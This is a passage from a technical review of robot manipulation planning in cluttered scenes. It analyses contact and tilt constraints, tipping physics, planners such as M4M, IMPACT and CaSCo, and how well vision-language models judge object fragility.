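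The summed distance doesn't show how movement is divided among objects. Ten shifts of 3 cm may leave a shelf slightly untidy, while a single shift of 30 cm can carry an object over the edge. Ni and colleagues partly address this by also reporting success against the number of disturbed objects. Their two-stage policies reach about 80% success if an episode may disturb up to two objects, or if the summed distance may be up to a metre. An episode could meet either limit even if an object fell off the counter. A separate limit for each object would exclude such episodes, and would let an engineer allow a carton to move 5 cm and a glass not to move at all.

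The 1 cm threshold is close to a ban on contact in scenes like the shelf. A robot that moves the carton 3 cm, takes the jar and leaves has done everything right, yet it scores the same as one that swept the shelf clear. For the carton to count as undisturbed, the robot would have to push it back at least 2 cm, touching it again beside the wine glass just to improve the score.

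## Limiting what may happen to a pushed object

The owner of a shelf may not mind where a carton ends up, as long as it doesn't fall over or slide into a glass. An interaction constraint expresses this kind of preference by allowing the robot to touch and move an object while restricting what may happen to the object in the process.

### Tilt, speed and falling

Saxena and Likhachev use three constraints for movable objects, which may not fall off the shelf, tilt by more than 25° or move faster than 1 metre per second. Nothing may touch the objects they label immovable, such as walls or the glass of juice in their fridge scene. A state x of the scene lists the arm's joint positions and the position and orientation of every object. It is valid if every object meets its constraints. The planner looks for a sequence of states that solves

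minimise Σ c(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) subject to: every xₜ is valid,

where c grows with the distance the arm's joints travel. Contact and displacement add nothing to this cost.

*Randomized Physics-based Motion Planning for Grasping in Cluttered and Uncertain Environments* (2017) had already used a similar list of constraints. Objects had to stay below a speed threshold and remain on their supporting surface, and the robot could not touch the target before it was in position to grasp it. The final positions of the other objects did not matter.

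These constraints apply at every moment, unlike a penalty on final position. If the glass topples and the robot stands it back up, the plan still violates the constraints because the glass tilted past 25°. The constraints also cover objects that the robot never touches, so a plan is invalid if a carton knocks the glass over.

How strict a 25° limit is depends on the object. A tilting object falls once its centre of mass passes the edge it rests on, at an angle of arctan(b/c), where b is half the object's width and c is the height of its centre of mass. This angle is 24° for the carton if it is 20 cm tall and evenly filled, and 27° for the wine glass if its centre of mass is 7 cm above the shelf, so the limit is close to the point where either would fall anyway. The limit also does little to prevent spills from open containers. A cup 8 cm across spills at 25° unless the liquid is at least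 1.9 cm below the rim.

The speed limit is generous too. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, an object that starts at 1 metre per second slides 13 cm before it stops. The strike described earlier, which sends the carton off at 49 cm per second, is well within the limit. A glass that hits the side wall at 1 metre per second is moving as fast as one dropped from 5 cm. Like a measure of final distance, the constraints do not account for the force on a jammed carton.

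### When an object slides and when it tips

A slow push either slides an object or tips it, depending on which takes less force. Let m be the object's mass, μ its friction coefficient with the shelf, b the half-width of its base along the push, and h the height at which the robot pushes. The object starts to slide when the push F overcomes friction:

F = μmg.

A push can also turn the object about its far bottom edge, while the object's weight holds it down. The push acts at a height h above that edge, and the weight acts at a horizontal distance b from it. The two balance when Fh = mgb, so tipping starts at

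F = mgb/h.

As the force rises from zero, the object tips first if mgb/h is less than μmg, which simplifies to

μh > b.

| | Carton | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Force to slide | 1.96 N | 0.59 N |
| Force to tip, pushed at 10 cm | 2.21 N | 0.51 N |
| Result of a slow push at 10 cm | Slides | Tips |
| Greatest height at which a push still slides it (b/μ) | 11.3 cm | 8.8 cm |
| Force to tip, pushed at 3 cm | 7.4 N | 1.7 N |

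A 5 N force limit therefore cannot protect the glass. As the glass tilts, its centre of mass moves towards the supporting edge, so tilting it further takes less and less force. A hand that keeps pressing just hard enough to start the tilt will push the glass all the way over.

Mass cancels out of the condition μh > b, so whether a carton tips or slides doesn't depend on how full it is, although a full one needs a stronger push. Pushing lower is a better remedy than pushing more gently, because a glass pushed 3 cm above the shelf slides at a much smaller force than it would take to tip it. The gripper in the shelf scene touches objects at 10 cm, so it would need a lower approach or a longer finger.

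With μ = 0.4 and h = 10 cm, μh is 4 cm, just under the half-width of 4.5 cm, so the carton slides. If the true friction coefficient were 0.46, the carton would tip. The derivation leaves out friction at the fingertip, which can add some resistance to tipping, and assumes a slow push. A sharp blow above the centre of mass can tip an object that a slow push would slide.

A plan can satisfy a tilt limit and still be risky for the glass. To make 3 cm of room at a height of 10 cm, the gripper would have to tilt the glass by about 17°. This is below both the 25° limit and the 27° at which the glass would fall, so a simulated glass would rock back upright once the gripper left. A planner that checked only tilt, speed and falling could accept the plan, even though a slightly more top-heavy glass would fall.

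### Push-grasping and the space to clear

Much of the earlier work on pushing in clutter treated it as motion in a plane and assumed that objects stay upright. *Push-Grasping with Dexterous Hands* (Dogar and Srinivasa, 2010) introduced a movement in which an open hand travels in a straight line along a table until the object is between its fingers, and then closes. The hand sweeps a wide strip, so it can catch the object even if the camera has misjudged its position. Pushing can also reduce the robot's uncertainty about that position. Once a flat hand is moving a carton, the near side of the carton must be against the hand, even if the camera's estimate was wrong.

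Dogar and Srinivasa plan a push-grasp by computing its capture region, the set of starting positions from which the object ends up in the hand. The region depends on the friction between finger and object and on how the object's weight is spread over its base. Because both are hard to know, Dogar and Srinivasa assume the worst case, a very rough finger and weight concentrated at the rim, which both make the object travel further with the finger before it rolls into the hand. In 150 pushes with a real robot, every object that started inside the predicted region ended up in the hand, as did some that started outside it.

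They compared the method with a planner that looks for one fixed hand position that would grasp the object wherever it might be. With typical position errors of 2 cm and no clutter, the fixed-grasp planner found no solution in ten simulated scenes, while the push-grasp planner solved all ten. In heavy clutter with the same errors, the push-grasp planner still solved three. Its hand had to avoid the surrounding objects because this first version pushed only the target.

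Dogar and Srinivasa extended the method to pushing obstacles out of the way in *A Framework for Push-Grasping in Clutter* (2011) and *A Planning Framework for Non-Prehensile Manipulation under Clutter and Uncertainty* (2012). The planner works backwards from the final grasp of the target, which it plans as if the arm could pass through movable objects. The space that the arm and the target sweep through becomes a "negative goal region", which every movable object has to leave. If the carton overlaps this region, the planner looks for a push that moves it out, again ignoring other movable objects. The space needed for that push then joins the region, and any object in it has to move too. The robot carries out the actions in reverse order, starting with the last push planned.

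In one test, a can stood behind a box too large for the robot to grip. The robot swept the box aside and reached in. A version of the planner that could only pick up and place objects found no solution.

The 2012 planner allows for position errors by reserving space everywhere an object might be. As the reserved region grows, the planner can run out of places to put objects. It also moves each object at most once and pushes objects one at a time. *Physics-Based Grasp Planning Through Clutter* (Dogar, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012) removed the one-at-a-time restriction by letting the hand push several obstacles aside on its way to the target.

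Dogar and Srinivasa's worst-case reasoning doesn't cover toppling. In the planar model, the object's mass and its friction with the table don't affect its path, so the robot doesn't need to know them. But friction with the table helps determine whether the object topples. The two researchers assume that objects do not topple easily, and the robot pushes as low as it can. One object had toppled when the hand pushed it too high.

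An engineer could treat tipping in the same cautious way. If the friction coefficient might be anything up to 0.6, a slow push below a height of b/0.6 will always slide the object rather than tip it. That limit is 7.5 cm for the carton and 5.8 cm for the glass.

### How M4M plans

Roboticists call the general problem manipulation among movable objects. Gordon Wilfong showed that planning with movable obstacles is NP-hard when the obstacles may end up anywhere and PSPACE-hard when each must reach a specified place (cited in Ahn and Mavrogiannis, 2024, *ReloPush*). In the shelf scene, the carton has no specified final place, but the search is still large. If objects can tilt as well as slide, each adds six position and orientation variables instead of three, so fifteen objects add 90.

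Saxena and Likhachev's planner, M4M, splits this search into two steps. It first decides where the objects should go and then checks whether the robot can push them there. It borrows the first step from multi-agent pathfinding, the problem of routing many robots through a shared space without collisions.

1. M4M starts with the quick test described earlier, planning a retrieval as if the movable objects were absent. As in the 2012 planner, the movable objects have to leave the space that the arm sweeps through.
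2. It puts all the objects back and tries to plan a retrieval that touches none of them. If it finds one, planning is complete.
3. Otherwise, it treats the movable objects as if they could drive themselves. At each time step, an object may stay where it is or move 1 cm along the shelf in one of four directions. A standard algorithm finds routes that take every object out of the swept space without any collisions.
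4. It takes an object that has to move and converts its route into a push made of straight segments. The gripper starts behind the object, 3 cm above the shelf. The arm has to reach this starting point without touching anything and must be able to follow every segment. M4M varies the gripper's positions at random, so repeated attempts give different pushes.
5. It runs the push in a physics simulator. If any object breaks a constraint, M4M discards the push and tries another. If none does, it keeps the push, updates the positions of the objects and returns to step 2.

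Step 3 often identifies objects that are not in the arm's way. In one of Saxena and Likhachev's scenes, objects A and B block the arm, but C also has to move because it stands where A needs to go. A single push may also move several objects, and they may lean on one another as long as each stays within its limits.

M4M therefore pushes objects deliberately to clear the shelf, then plans a collision-free path for the retrieval. Incidental contact occurs only when its pushes disturb other objects.

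With the glass on the shelf marked as immovable, M4M would try to move the carton at least 3 cm sideways. But the 8 cm gap is too narrow for the gripper to get beside the carton, so M4M would need either a gripper that fits into the gap with its fingers closed or a different route for the carton.

### Results in simulation

Saxena and Likhachev tested M4M on 300 random scenes, 100 each with 5, 10 and 15 movable objects. Every scene also contained four immovable obstacles, and each planner had two minutes.

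| Planner | 5 movable objects | 10 movable objects | 15 movable objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4M | 92% | 73% | 62% |
| M4M with step 3 run only once | 79% | 54% | 36% |
| RRT | 55% | 40% | 26% |
| KPIECE | 48% | 33% | 17% |
| Dogar and Srinivasa's method, adapted | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| Selective Simulation | 33% | 21% | 16% |

RRT and KPIECE are general-purpose planners that try random arm movements. Selective Simulation adds objects to its physics simulation only when it finds that they matter. It moved one joint at a time by a fixed amount, which hardly moved the objects, and it succeeded only where its first planned movement worked. The adapted version of Dogar and Srinivasa's method used M4M's pushes and simulator but had no guidance on where each object should go. These disadvantages account for part of M4M's lead.

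Comparing M4M with a version that runs step 3 only once shows the value of replanning. Objects seldom end up exactly where the pathfinding algorithm sends them, so the routes need updating after each push. M4M solves 1.7 times as many problems as RRT with 5 movable objects, 1.8 times as many with 10 and 2.4 times as many with 15, although according to the paper's summary it solves at least twice as many as the baselines.

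Many of the scenes did not require contact. In at least half of the five-object scenes it solved, M4M spent essentially no time simulating pushes, so it must have found a collision-free retrieval straight away. Its solutions averaged 0.8 pushes with five objects, 1.9 with ten and 3.1 with fifteen.

*Planning for Manipulation among Movable Objects* (Saxena and Likhachev, 2023) gives a better picture of the harder cases. Saxena and Likhachev sorted 200 scenes by the number of movable objects in the space swept by the first planned retrieval. They also introduced an improved planner, E-M4M, and raised the time limit to five minutes. The table shows how many scenes each planner solved.

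| Planner | One object in the way (98 scenes) | Two (63 scenes) | More than two (39 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-M4M | 97 | 45 | 15 |
| E-M4M without stored results | 82 | 25 | 7 |
| M4M | 78 | 25 | 7 |
| RRT | 33 | 7 | 1 |

M4M solved only 18% of the scenes with more than two objects in the way, even with the longer time limit. One reason is that it uses the first valid push it finds and can't undo it. If that push moves the carton to where another object needed to go, M4M has to continue from there. E-M4M keeps track of several arrangements of the shelf and can return to an earlier one. When a push fails, it uses the pathfinding algorithm to find a destination well away from the one that failed.

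The wider search helps only if the planner doesn't waste simulations. Simulating one push takes 2 to 6 seconds, so at most 50 to 150 fit in five minutes. E-M4M stores the results of earlier pushes and uses them to avoid repeating similar ones. Without these stored results, it solved no more problems in the two harder groups than M4M did.

### What a simulated guarantee is worth

All of these planners knew the exact mass, shape and friction of every simulated object. Their success rates therefore measure how well they search, and tests on a real robot are better evidence of whether the plans work. Saxena and Likhachev ran their real-robot tests on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The target was a can of soup in a fridge compartment that also held four movable household objects.

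M4M retrieved the can in 12 of 16 runs. In each failure, an object broke a constraint during execution, although the same plan had met every constraint in simulation. E-M4M succeeded in 15 of 20 runs. Four of its five failures came from wrong friction values, and in the fifth an object caught on ridges in the fridge shelf that the simulator did not include. Both planners succeeded 75% of the time. The samples are small, but the equal rates suggest that better search does little when the main problem is an inaccurate model.

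At M4M's pushing height of 3 cm, an object 10 cm wide tips on a flat shelf only if its friction coefficient exceeds 1.7, which is unusually high. Wrong friction values more likely changed how far objects turned or slid, and so what they ran into, which can also make a plan fail. A ridge can cause tipping at any friction coefficient because it stops the base from sliding. The carton, pushed at 3 cm against a ridge, would tip at 7.4 N.

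The simulator's result is also only pass or fail, so it doesn't show how close a plan comes to failing. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the simulated carton slides whether the robot pushes it at a height of 10 cm or 3 cm, so both pushes pass. But the high push fails if the real coefficient is 0.46, while the low push works up to 1.5. Small risks also add up over several pushes. If each push has an independent 90% chance of going as planned, a three-push plan has a 73% chance.

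A planner could simulate each push many times with different friction values. If a push passes 29 random trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that its chance of failure is below 10%, because a push that fails one time in ten would pass all 29 less than 5% of the time. At 2 to 6 seconds per simulation, 29 trials take one to three minutes for a single push. The result holds only if the random values resemble the real shelf, and varying the friction would not have revealed the ridges in the fridge.

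King's doctoral thesis, *Robust Rearrangement Planning Using Nonprehensile Interaction* (2016), accounts for this kind of uncertainty by treating rearrangement as conformant probabilistic planning, in which the robot looks for a fixed sequence of actions that is likely to work whichever possible situation it is in.

Another approach is to choose pushes whose outcome depends less on friction. In *Stable Pushing*, Lynch and Mason (1996) point out that if the pusher touches the object at several points, the object stays fixed to the pusher for some pushing directions. A wide, flat hand against the side of the carton could push this way, but a single fingertip could not.

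A robot can also slow down where mistakes would be serious. In *Pushing Fast and Slow* (2018), the planner uses a single fast push when the task tolerates large errors, finishing in under two seconds, and small pushes when the task requires accuracy. In that second task, a controller that ignored uncertainty pushed the object off the edge. In clutter, the planner slows the robot near the target, where failure is more likely.

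### Planners from 2024 to 2026

Recent planners deal with model error mainly by watching how the objects move and correcting for any deviation. *Object-Centric Kinodynamic Planning for Nonprehensile Robot Rearrangement Manipulation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts much as M4M does, by planning how the objects should move as if they could move themselves. But the robot then chooses each short push based on the objects' current positions, so if the carton turns more than expected, the next push can correct it. The method handled up to 100 objects in simulation and 32 on a real table.

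Feedback could have prevented some of the PR2's failures, such as those in which an object gradually drifted off course. It helps less with a glass that starts to fall, because the robot has to notice the tilt and stop within a fraction of a second. Ren and colleagues assume that objects slide slowly without rolling or flipping, and require only that the objects stay inside the workspace.

Ahn and Mavrogiannis also use stable pushing, with a small robot car that rearranges up to nine blocks using a flat bumper. Their planner builds a graph whose connections are pushes the car can make without losing the block, which rules out sharp turns. If a push would need a turn too wide for the workspace, the car first moves the block to a better starting position. In real-world tests, the car lost contact with blocks less often with this planner than with two methods that lacked the graph.

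The blocks in these tests are 15 cm cubes, which are hard to tip. A cube pushed at or below half its height slides unless its friction coefficient with the floor exceeds 1. Good results with these cubes are therefore weak evidence about objects that tip easily, such as wine glasses.

Planning for objects first may produce moves that the robot cannot make. *Manipulation-Feasible Navigation Among Movable Obstacles with Discrete-Contact Pushing* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a mobile robot that pushes large boxes out of its path. Before accepting a new position for a box, the planner checks that the robot can reach every contact point it needs, switch between them and continue on its way afterwards. On the shelf, this kind of check would reject pushing the carton sideways from inside the gap. If no direct move works, a language model suggests which other objects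 to move first, and an ordinary geometric planner tests the suggestion.

*GAPG* (2026) replaces explicit prediction with a learned score. Two depth cameras record the scene as a point cloud, and a neural network rates each candidate push from the positions of the target, the other objects and the point of contact. The robot then makes the highest-scoring push. Choosing a push this way requires no friction value, but an engineer cannot tell from the score alone whether a low-rated push would tip the glass or merely fail to help.

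The planners of Ren, Ahn and Wang and their colleagues all describe an object by its position and rotation on a flat surface. Their models cannot represent a tilt of 25°, so adding Saxena and Likhachev's tilt constraint would require changing the model. A planner for the shelf would need to combine these planners' feedback and reachability checks with M4M's three-dimensional physics, and ideally with a touch sensor to detect when an object starts to lean.

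The robot would also need to know which objects it may push. Saxena and Likhachev label each object as movable or immovable in advance, and Wang and colleagues assume such labels are available. On the shelf, this label matters more than the exact tilt limit. A plan that tilts the glass by 17° is valid if the glass is labeled movable, but the robot has to leave the glass alone if it is labeled immovable.

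## Deciding which objects may be touched

Labeling an object "movable" requires judging whether it can survive a push and whether pushing it could damage anything nearby. A carton survives a push that would break a wine glass. It does no harm if it slides into empty space, but may break a glass in its path. Researchers have tried leaving these judgments to an engineer, the robot's user or a VLM.

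### Leaves that a robot may push through

Limes often grow deep inside a thicket of leaves, so a robot that has to avoid every leaf can seldom reach one. Nemlekar, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic Lime Picking by Considering Leaves as Permeable Obstacles*, let the arm push through leaves at a price but forbid it to touch stems. Their planner looks for the path with the lowest value of

length + C × n,

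where n is the number of points along the path at which the arm touches leaves, and C is a fixed cost per point.

C sets how much extra distance the planner will accept to avoid a given amount of damage. In a two-dimensional test, a wall of leaves with thick and thin parts stood between the start and the goal. With C = 100, the planner eventually found a way through a thin part. With C = 1, it went straight through the thickest part, because the extra distance of a detour outweighed the damage it would have avoided.

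The total also depends on how closely the planner spaces its points. If the arm passes through 12 cm of leaves, points 3 cm apart give a cost of 4C, while points 1 cm apart give 12C for the same damage. Nemlekar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they assume that damage is proportional to cost because damage to foliage is hard to measure. In their simulated lime-picking test, an improved search reduced the average path cost from 823 to 423, but they did not count torn leaves.

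Leaves can also stop a robot from picking the fruit. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) describes a learned picking policy that has no model of contact with the canopy. The policy picked 88.5% of fruits when leaves hid less than a quarter of the fruit, and 76% when they hid three quarters or more. Some attempts failed because the foliage stopped the arm, and others because contact knocked the fruit off the magnet that held it. A robot can instead move the leaves on purpose, as in *Safe Leaf Manipulation for Accurate Shape and Pose Estimation of Occluded Fruits* (2024), whose method chooses the movements that reveal most of the fruit with the least damage to leaves.

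Using the same contact penalty for all leaves is reasonable because they are much alike and mostly spring back. Objects on a kitchen shelf differ far more and stay where the robot pushes them.

### Naming the objects that may be hit

A user could tell the robot what it may hit. *Language-Conditioned Path Planning* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adds this information to the collision check, C(o, s, l), as an input l that names the objects the arm may hit. The check reports a collision only if the arm in configuration s hits something else in scene o. With l = "carton", it allows a configuration that presses on the carton but rejects one that touches a glass.

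The approach, called LAPP, needs no three-dimensional model of the scene. A neural network predicts the result of a collision check from one camera image, the arm's joint positions and the language instruction. Xie and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 simulated scenes, where a conventional collision checker supplied the correct answers.

| Test, with one object named | Correct predictions |
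|---|---|
| Familiar object, familiar name | 78.9% |
| Familiar object, synonym | 63.9% |
| New object of a familiar kind | 70.6% |
| Object of an unfamiliar kind | 54.7% |

A user who says "box" instead of "carton" may get a much less reliable check. Even at 78.9% accuracy, the predictions for a path with ten configurations would all be correct only 9% of the time if the errors were independent. But the planner succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts to reach a target with one object named and in 9 of 10 attempts to push an object, so evidently the errors aren't independent or many of them do no harm.

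A robot that is allowed to hit the carton may hit it in any way, including by pushing it into the glass. Xie and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their function does not consider what happens to an object after the robot hits it. Ling and colleagues encountered the problem when they tested LAPP on a scene with a pitcher that the robot was allowed to hit. The robot pushed the pitcher ahead of itself, and the pitcher then blocked it from reaching the target.

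LAPP lets the objects' owner decide which ones the robot may touch, but the owner has to name the permitted objects for every new scene.

### How IMPACT scores objects and pushes

IMPACT, the system by Ling and colleagues, uses a VLM to judge each object and estimates the effect of the surroundings by sampling possible pushes.

A segmentation program first outlines and numbers the objects in a photograph. The vision-language model GPT-4o receives this image, a list of the objects, and some general principles about tolerance to contact. It scores each object with a whole number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning less tolerance. In one scene it gave a toy bear 3 and a wine glass 8. The target gets −1, which steers the planner toward it.

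Depth cameras show where each object is, so the program can fill a three-dimensional grid V with the scores. It then flattens the grid into a map seen from above:

M[x, y] = the largest V[x, y, z] at any height z.

Ling and colleagues tested the system on tabletops. To use it on a shelf, an engineer would have to exclude the overhead board from the grid, or every cell under the board would get the board's score.

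The map M gives the same cost to a carton from every side. To add direction, the program takes each point on the edge of an object that scores 5 or less and samples pushes that start there. The samples vary in length and by up to 25° either side of a push straight into the object. For each one, the program checks whether the displaced object would overlap anything else and assigns a safety score u:

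- 1 if the object hits nothing
- 0.6 if it hits an object that scores 5 or less
- 0.1 if it hits an object that scores 6 or more
- 0.025 if it hits the target.

The safety of the edge point is the weighted average

f = Σ lᵢuᵢ / Σ lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the weight of sample i. Short, straight pushes weigh most. The longest sampled push has only about a seventh of the weight of the shortest in the same direction, although long pushes are the most likely to reach a neighbouring object.

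The final map combines the object's score with the safety of the push:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)(10 − 10f),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α near 1, the cost depends mostly on what the object is, and with α near 0, mostly on what it would hit. Each edge point has one natural push direction, straight into the object, so a single number per point is enough to make the cost depend on the side from which the robot pushes.

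A* search, which always extends the most promising partial plan, then looks for the lowest-cost sequence of three kinds of action. The gripper can move to a neighbouring position at a cost equal to the distance, rotate at a cost of 1.8, or push at a cost of 8 + 10M′. After each push, the planner records the object's new position and continues from there. It adds a penalty for coming close to objects that score 6 or more, and it rejects any gripper position that overlaps one. In one scene with a stack of books, the planner chose to rotate and push, at a cost of 23.5, over a detour without pushing, at a cost of 50.

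### The maps on the shelf

Suppose the carton scores 3, the glass scores 8, α is 0.5, and the side wall counts as an object with a high score. The outcomes in the table are also invented for illustration.

| Push on the carton | Assumed outcomes, by weight | f | M | M′ | Cost of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the gap, towards the wall | 80% hit nothing, 20% hit the wall | 0.82 | 3 | 2.4 | 32 |
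| From the front, towards the jar | 40% hit nothing, 60% hit the jar | 0.415 | 3 | 4.4 | 52 |
| From the wall, towards the glass | 10% hit nothing, 90% hit the glass | 0.19 | 3 | 5.6 | 64 |

The map M gives all three pushes the same score, while M′ gives the best score to the one that moves the carton away from the glass. The planner would still have to get a fingertip to the side of the carton facing the glass.

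The glass is safe from deliberate pushes only because its score is above 5. If the VLM gave it a 5, the planner could push it, and a push into open space would have an M′ of 2.5 and a cost of 33, almost the same as the best push on the carton. The difference between scores of 5 and 6 therefore matters far more than the difference between 6 and 10.

The sampled pushes also cannot represent tipping. A push counts as safe if the object's outline ends up clear of everything else, so a glass that the robot would topple by pushing too high gets the same f as one that slides.

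### What permitting contact adds

Ling and colleagues ran 3,200 simulated trials in 20 crowded tabletop scenes. They tested three planners under three conditions: contact forbidden, contact allowed with every object's score set to zero, and contact allowed with the VLM's scores.

| Planner | Contact forbidden | All scores zero | VLM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* with the directional map | 15.75% | 65.00% | 73.75% (IMPACT) |
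| RRT | 28.75% | 44.50% | 57.25% |
| RRT* | 26.50% | 42.50% | 50.75% |

LAPP succeeded in 25% of trials. For the A* planner, permitting contact added 49 percentage points and the VLM's scores added another 9, so about 85% of the gain came from permitting contact. With RRT, permitting contact accounted for a little over half.

The 49 points probably overstate the benefit of contact, because the A* planner uses a flat map, in which an object blocks its cell at every height. It cannot plan to lift the arm over a low object, whereas RRT plans in three dimensions. With contact forbidden, A* reached the target in 23% of trials, compared with 67% for RRT. The zero-score planner gained 36 points over RRT's 28.75%, the best result without contact. On the shelf, the board above blocks the route over the top, so the A* planner would lose less by using a flat map.

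Accounting for push direction improved the success rate more than the VLM's scores did. An A* planner that used the scores but no directional map succeeded in 57.5% of trials, 16 points below IMPACT. The zero-score planner did better, at 65%. If the rest of its map was unchanged, it still avoided some pushes of one object into another, because the second formula penalizes them even when M is zero.

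RRT's plans avoided every object, as the ban on contact required, but during execution the robot still displaced the unsafe objects by 6.5 cm on average. Ling and colleagues explain that the arm sometimes had no continuous sequence of joint positions that would follow the planned path, so it came too close to obstacles. Some of these failures therefore came from poor execution and do not show that the scenes required contact.

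### What counted as success

A run succeeded if the gripper reached the target, the scores of all the objects the robot hit added up to less than 10, total contact lasted less than 100 seconds, and no unsafe object moved 10 cm or more. The time limit hardly mattered because no method averaged more than 9.4 seconds of contact. A person chose one or two unsafe objects per scene beforehand.

The limit on the total score is partly circular, because it grades the planner on the same scores the planner is designed to keep low. If GPT-4o misjudges an object, the error affects both the plan and its grade. This favours IMPACT over the zero-score planner, which does not use those scores, so the true benefit of the VLM's scores may be smaller than 9 points. Ling and colleagues also report no total scores for LAPP or the planners that avoid contact, so it is unclear how they applied the limit to these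 methods.

The limit can also reward the wrong behaviour. A robot that hits only the wine glass has a total of 8 and passes, while one that gently brushes four cartons has a total of 12 and fails.

The displacement limit doesn't depend on the VLM, but it is loose. A glass that slides 9 cm passes, wherever it stops. A mug 8 cm wide with its centre 4 cm above the table moves only about 8 cm when it falls on its side, so it can spill its coffee and still pass if it doesn't roll. Average displacement better shows how careful the planners were. Unsafe objects moved 2.5 cm on average with IMPACT, 3.8 cm with the same planner without direction, and 9.2 cm with LAPP. The VLM's scores alone didn't guarantee careful motion, since RRT moved unsafe objects 7.8 cm with the scores and 6.5 cm when avoiding all contact.

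### The real robot and the viewers

In trials on a real arm across ten tabletop scenes, IMPACT succeeded 61% of the time, while LAPP succeeded 49% of the time with objects it had seen in training and 40% with new ones. The comparison is rough because the 61% is an average over all ten scenes, and only two of them contained objects new to LAPP. If the 200 trials were spread evenly, the 40% comes from about 20 attempts. Ling and colleagues had also adapted LAPP to the real scenes with only 25 images.

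IMPACT observes the scene once, before planning, and does not observe it again while the arm moves. In one failure the robot got stuck on a toy bear, and in another the gripper rotated too late and hit a bottle. In the shelf scene, the carton could turn instead of sliding and knock over the glass while the arm kept moving towards the jar. Some other failures occurred because the VLM's scores did not match what people wanted.

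Ling and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of videos and asked which trajectory was more acceptable. Each person saw 20 of 100 simulated pairs, so about five people judged each pair. One video came from a planner with VLM scores, and the other from LAPP or from the same planner with contact forbidden. The planner with VLM scores won more pairs than it lost in every comparison. With RRT, it won 11 pairs, lost 6 and tied 3. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce at least 11 wins in the 17 untied pairs about one time in six.

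The study also had no videos from the zero-score planner. Viewers may have liked the robot's choice of what to touch, or they may simply have preferred a robot that reached the target.

### A mobile robot that corrects its labels

In *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a vision language model (VLM) to help a wheeled robot drive through clutter. A laser scanner measures the obstacles as a cloud of points, and the VLM identifies from the camera image which obstacles the robot may touch. The planner ignores the points on those obstacles and keeps a safety margin from the rest. A VLM is too slow to run on every scan, so the program reuses the VLM's last output and shifts it to match the robot's movement.

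In simulation, a movable obstacle left the robot too little room to pass beside it. The new planner got the robot through, while a planner that avoided all contact failed. In a scene with four fixed obstacles, the new planner succeeded 70% of the time. Its success rate rose to 90% when one of the four was movable and to 100% when two were. Li and colleagues also demonstrated the planner on a real robot, which drove through a curtain and pushed a small box, but they did not report success rates.

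Unlike IMPACT, this system reacts when a push fails. If the wheels should be moving the robot but its position hardly changes, the program relabels the obstacle as untouchable, backs up and plans another route. This corrects the label only when an obstacle is too heavy to move. If the robot knocks over a vase, the program registers no failure because the vase moved.

The labels also don't specify how to touch an object. The planner treats touchable objects as absent and sets no limit on force or speed. In the run with the narrow passage, the robot averaged 0.94 metres per second. That may be fine for a curtain, but on the shelf the arm would drive into the carton and could knock it into the glass.

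### Simulating what else will move

Kumar, Liu and Sung (2026), in *CaSCo*, address these knock-on collisions on a robot arm. A VLM assigns each object one of five risk levels, from negligible to critical, and the program converts each level into a fixed number. A physics simulator then predicts which objects a movement would disturb, whether the arm touches them or another object pushes them. The planner looks for the path that minimises

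J = the sum of rᵢ over all objects that move,

where rᵢ is the risk of object i. If the carton has a risk of 1 and the glass 10, pushing the carton into free space costs 1 and pushing it into the glass costs 11.

J counts each object once, as in minimum constraint removal, so a robot that has nudged the glass can then push it off the shelf without increasing J.

Kumar and colleagues compared planners in 20 simulated shelf scenes and 20 tabletop scenes. In the table below, risk is the median total over the runs that reached the goal.

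| Planner | Shelf: success | Shelf: risk | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with movable objects | 0% | n/a | 0% | n/a |
| Equal risks, objects assumed to stay put | 85% | 26.0 | 55% | 25.0 |
| VLM risks, objects assumed to stay put | 85% | 24.0 | 70% | 42.0 |
| VLM risks, simulated, direct contact only | 95% | 26.0 | 95% | 38.0 |
| CaSCo | 100% | 18.5 | 100% | 25.0 |

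The 0% in the first row suggests, but does not prove, that these scenes required contact.

Knowing which objects were risky helped little when the planner assumed that nothing would move. On the shelf, the VLM's risks lowered the median from 26 to 24. On the tabletop, the median was higher with the VLM's risks than with equal risks. The tabletop medians come from different sets of successful runs, but in matched scenes the planner also exceeded CaSCo by more with the VLM's risks (12.2 on average) than with equal risks (5.6). The intervals around these averages overlap, so the VLM's risks may not have worsened performance. Together with the large effect of push direction in IMPACT, the results suggest that predicting where objects will go is at least as important as scoring their risk.

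CaSCo's risk is lower partly because it minimises the same total that the test measures, and because its predictions and its test both come from a simulator with the same objects. On a real arm, Kumar and colleagues report only demonstrations. The system checks the scene after each short movement and replans if the objects are not where the simulator predicted, but a glass may already have fallen by then.

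### Can a VLM judge fragility?

Both IMPACT and CaSCo rely on a VLM to judge objects from images alone. In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tested such judgments by comparing a VLM's answers with those of people who had looked at the same household objects. The VLM agreed with people about which of two objects was more fragile in 78.4% of cases, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.9%. Extra training on such comparisons raised agreement to 94.6%, but this fell to 83.8% when the researchers reworded the question.

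These tests measure whether the VLM ranks objects correctly, but IMPACT also depends on the scores themselves. A VLM could rank the glass above the carton every time and still give the glass a score of 5, which would allow the robot to push it.

A VLM may also be judging the name more than the object. *Leveraging VLM-Based Pipelines to Annotate 3D Objects* (2023) compared answers based on a picture with answers based on the object's name alone. On a scale where 0 means the picture made no difference, questions about colour scored 0.89 and questions about fragility 0.11. A model like this would probably call a plastic wine glass fragile. That error is harmless unless it blocks the only route, but if the model judges a ceramic "box" to be sturdy because of its name, the robot may break it.

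Even when a VLM uses the image, it can rely too much on surface appearance. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) found that open-source VLMs did worse on objects with familiar shapes but unfamiliar materials. *PhysBench* (2025), which tested models on questions about the physical world, attributed most mistakes to failing to recognise what was in the image rather than to faulty reasoning.

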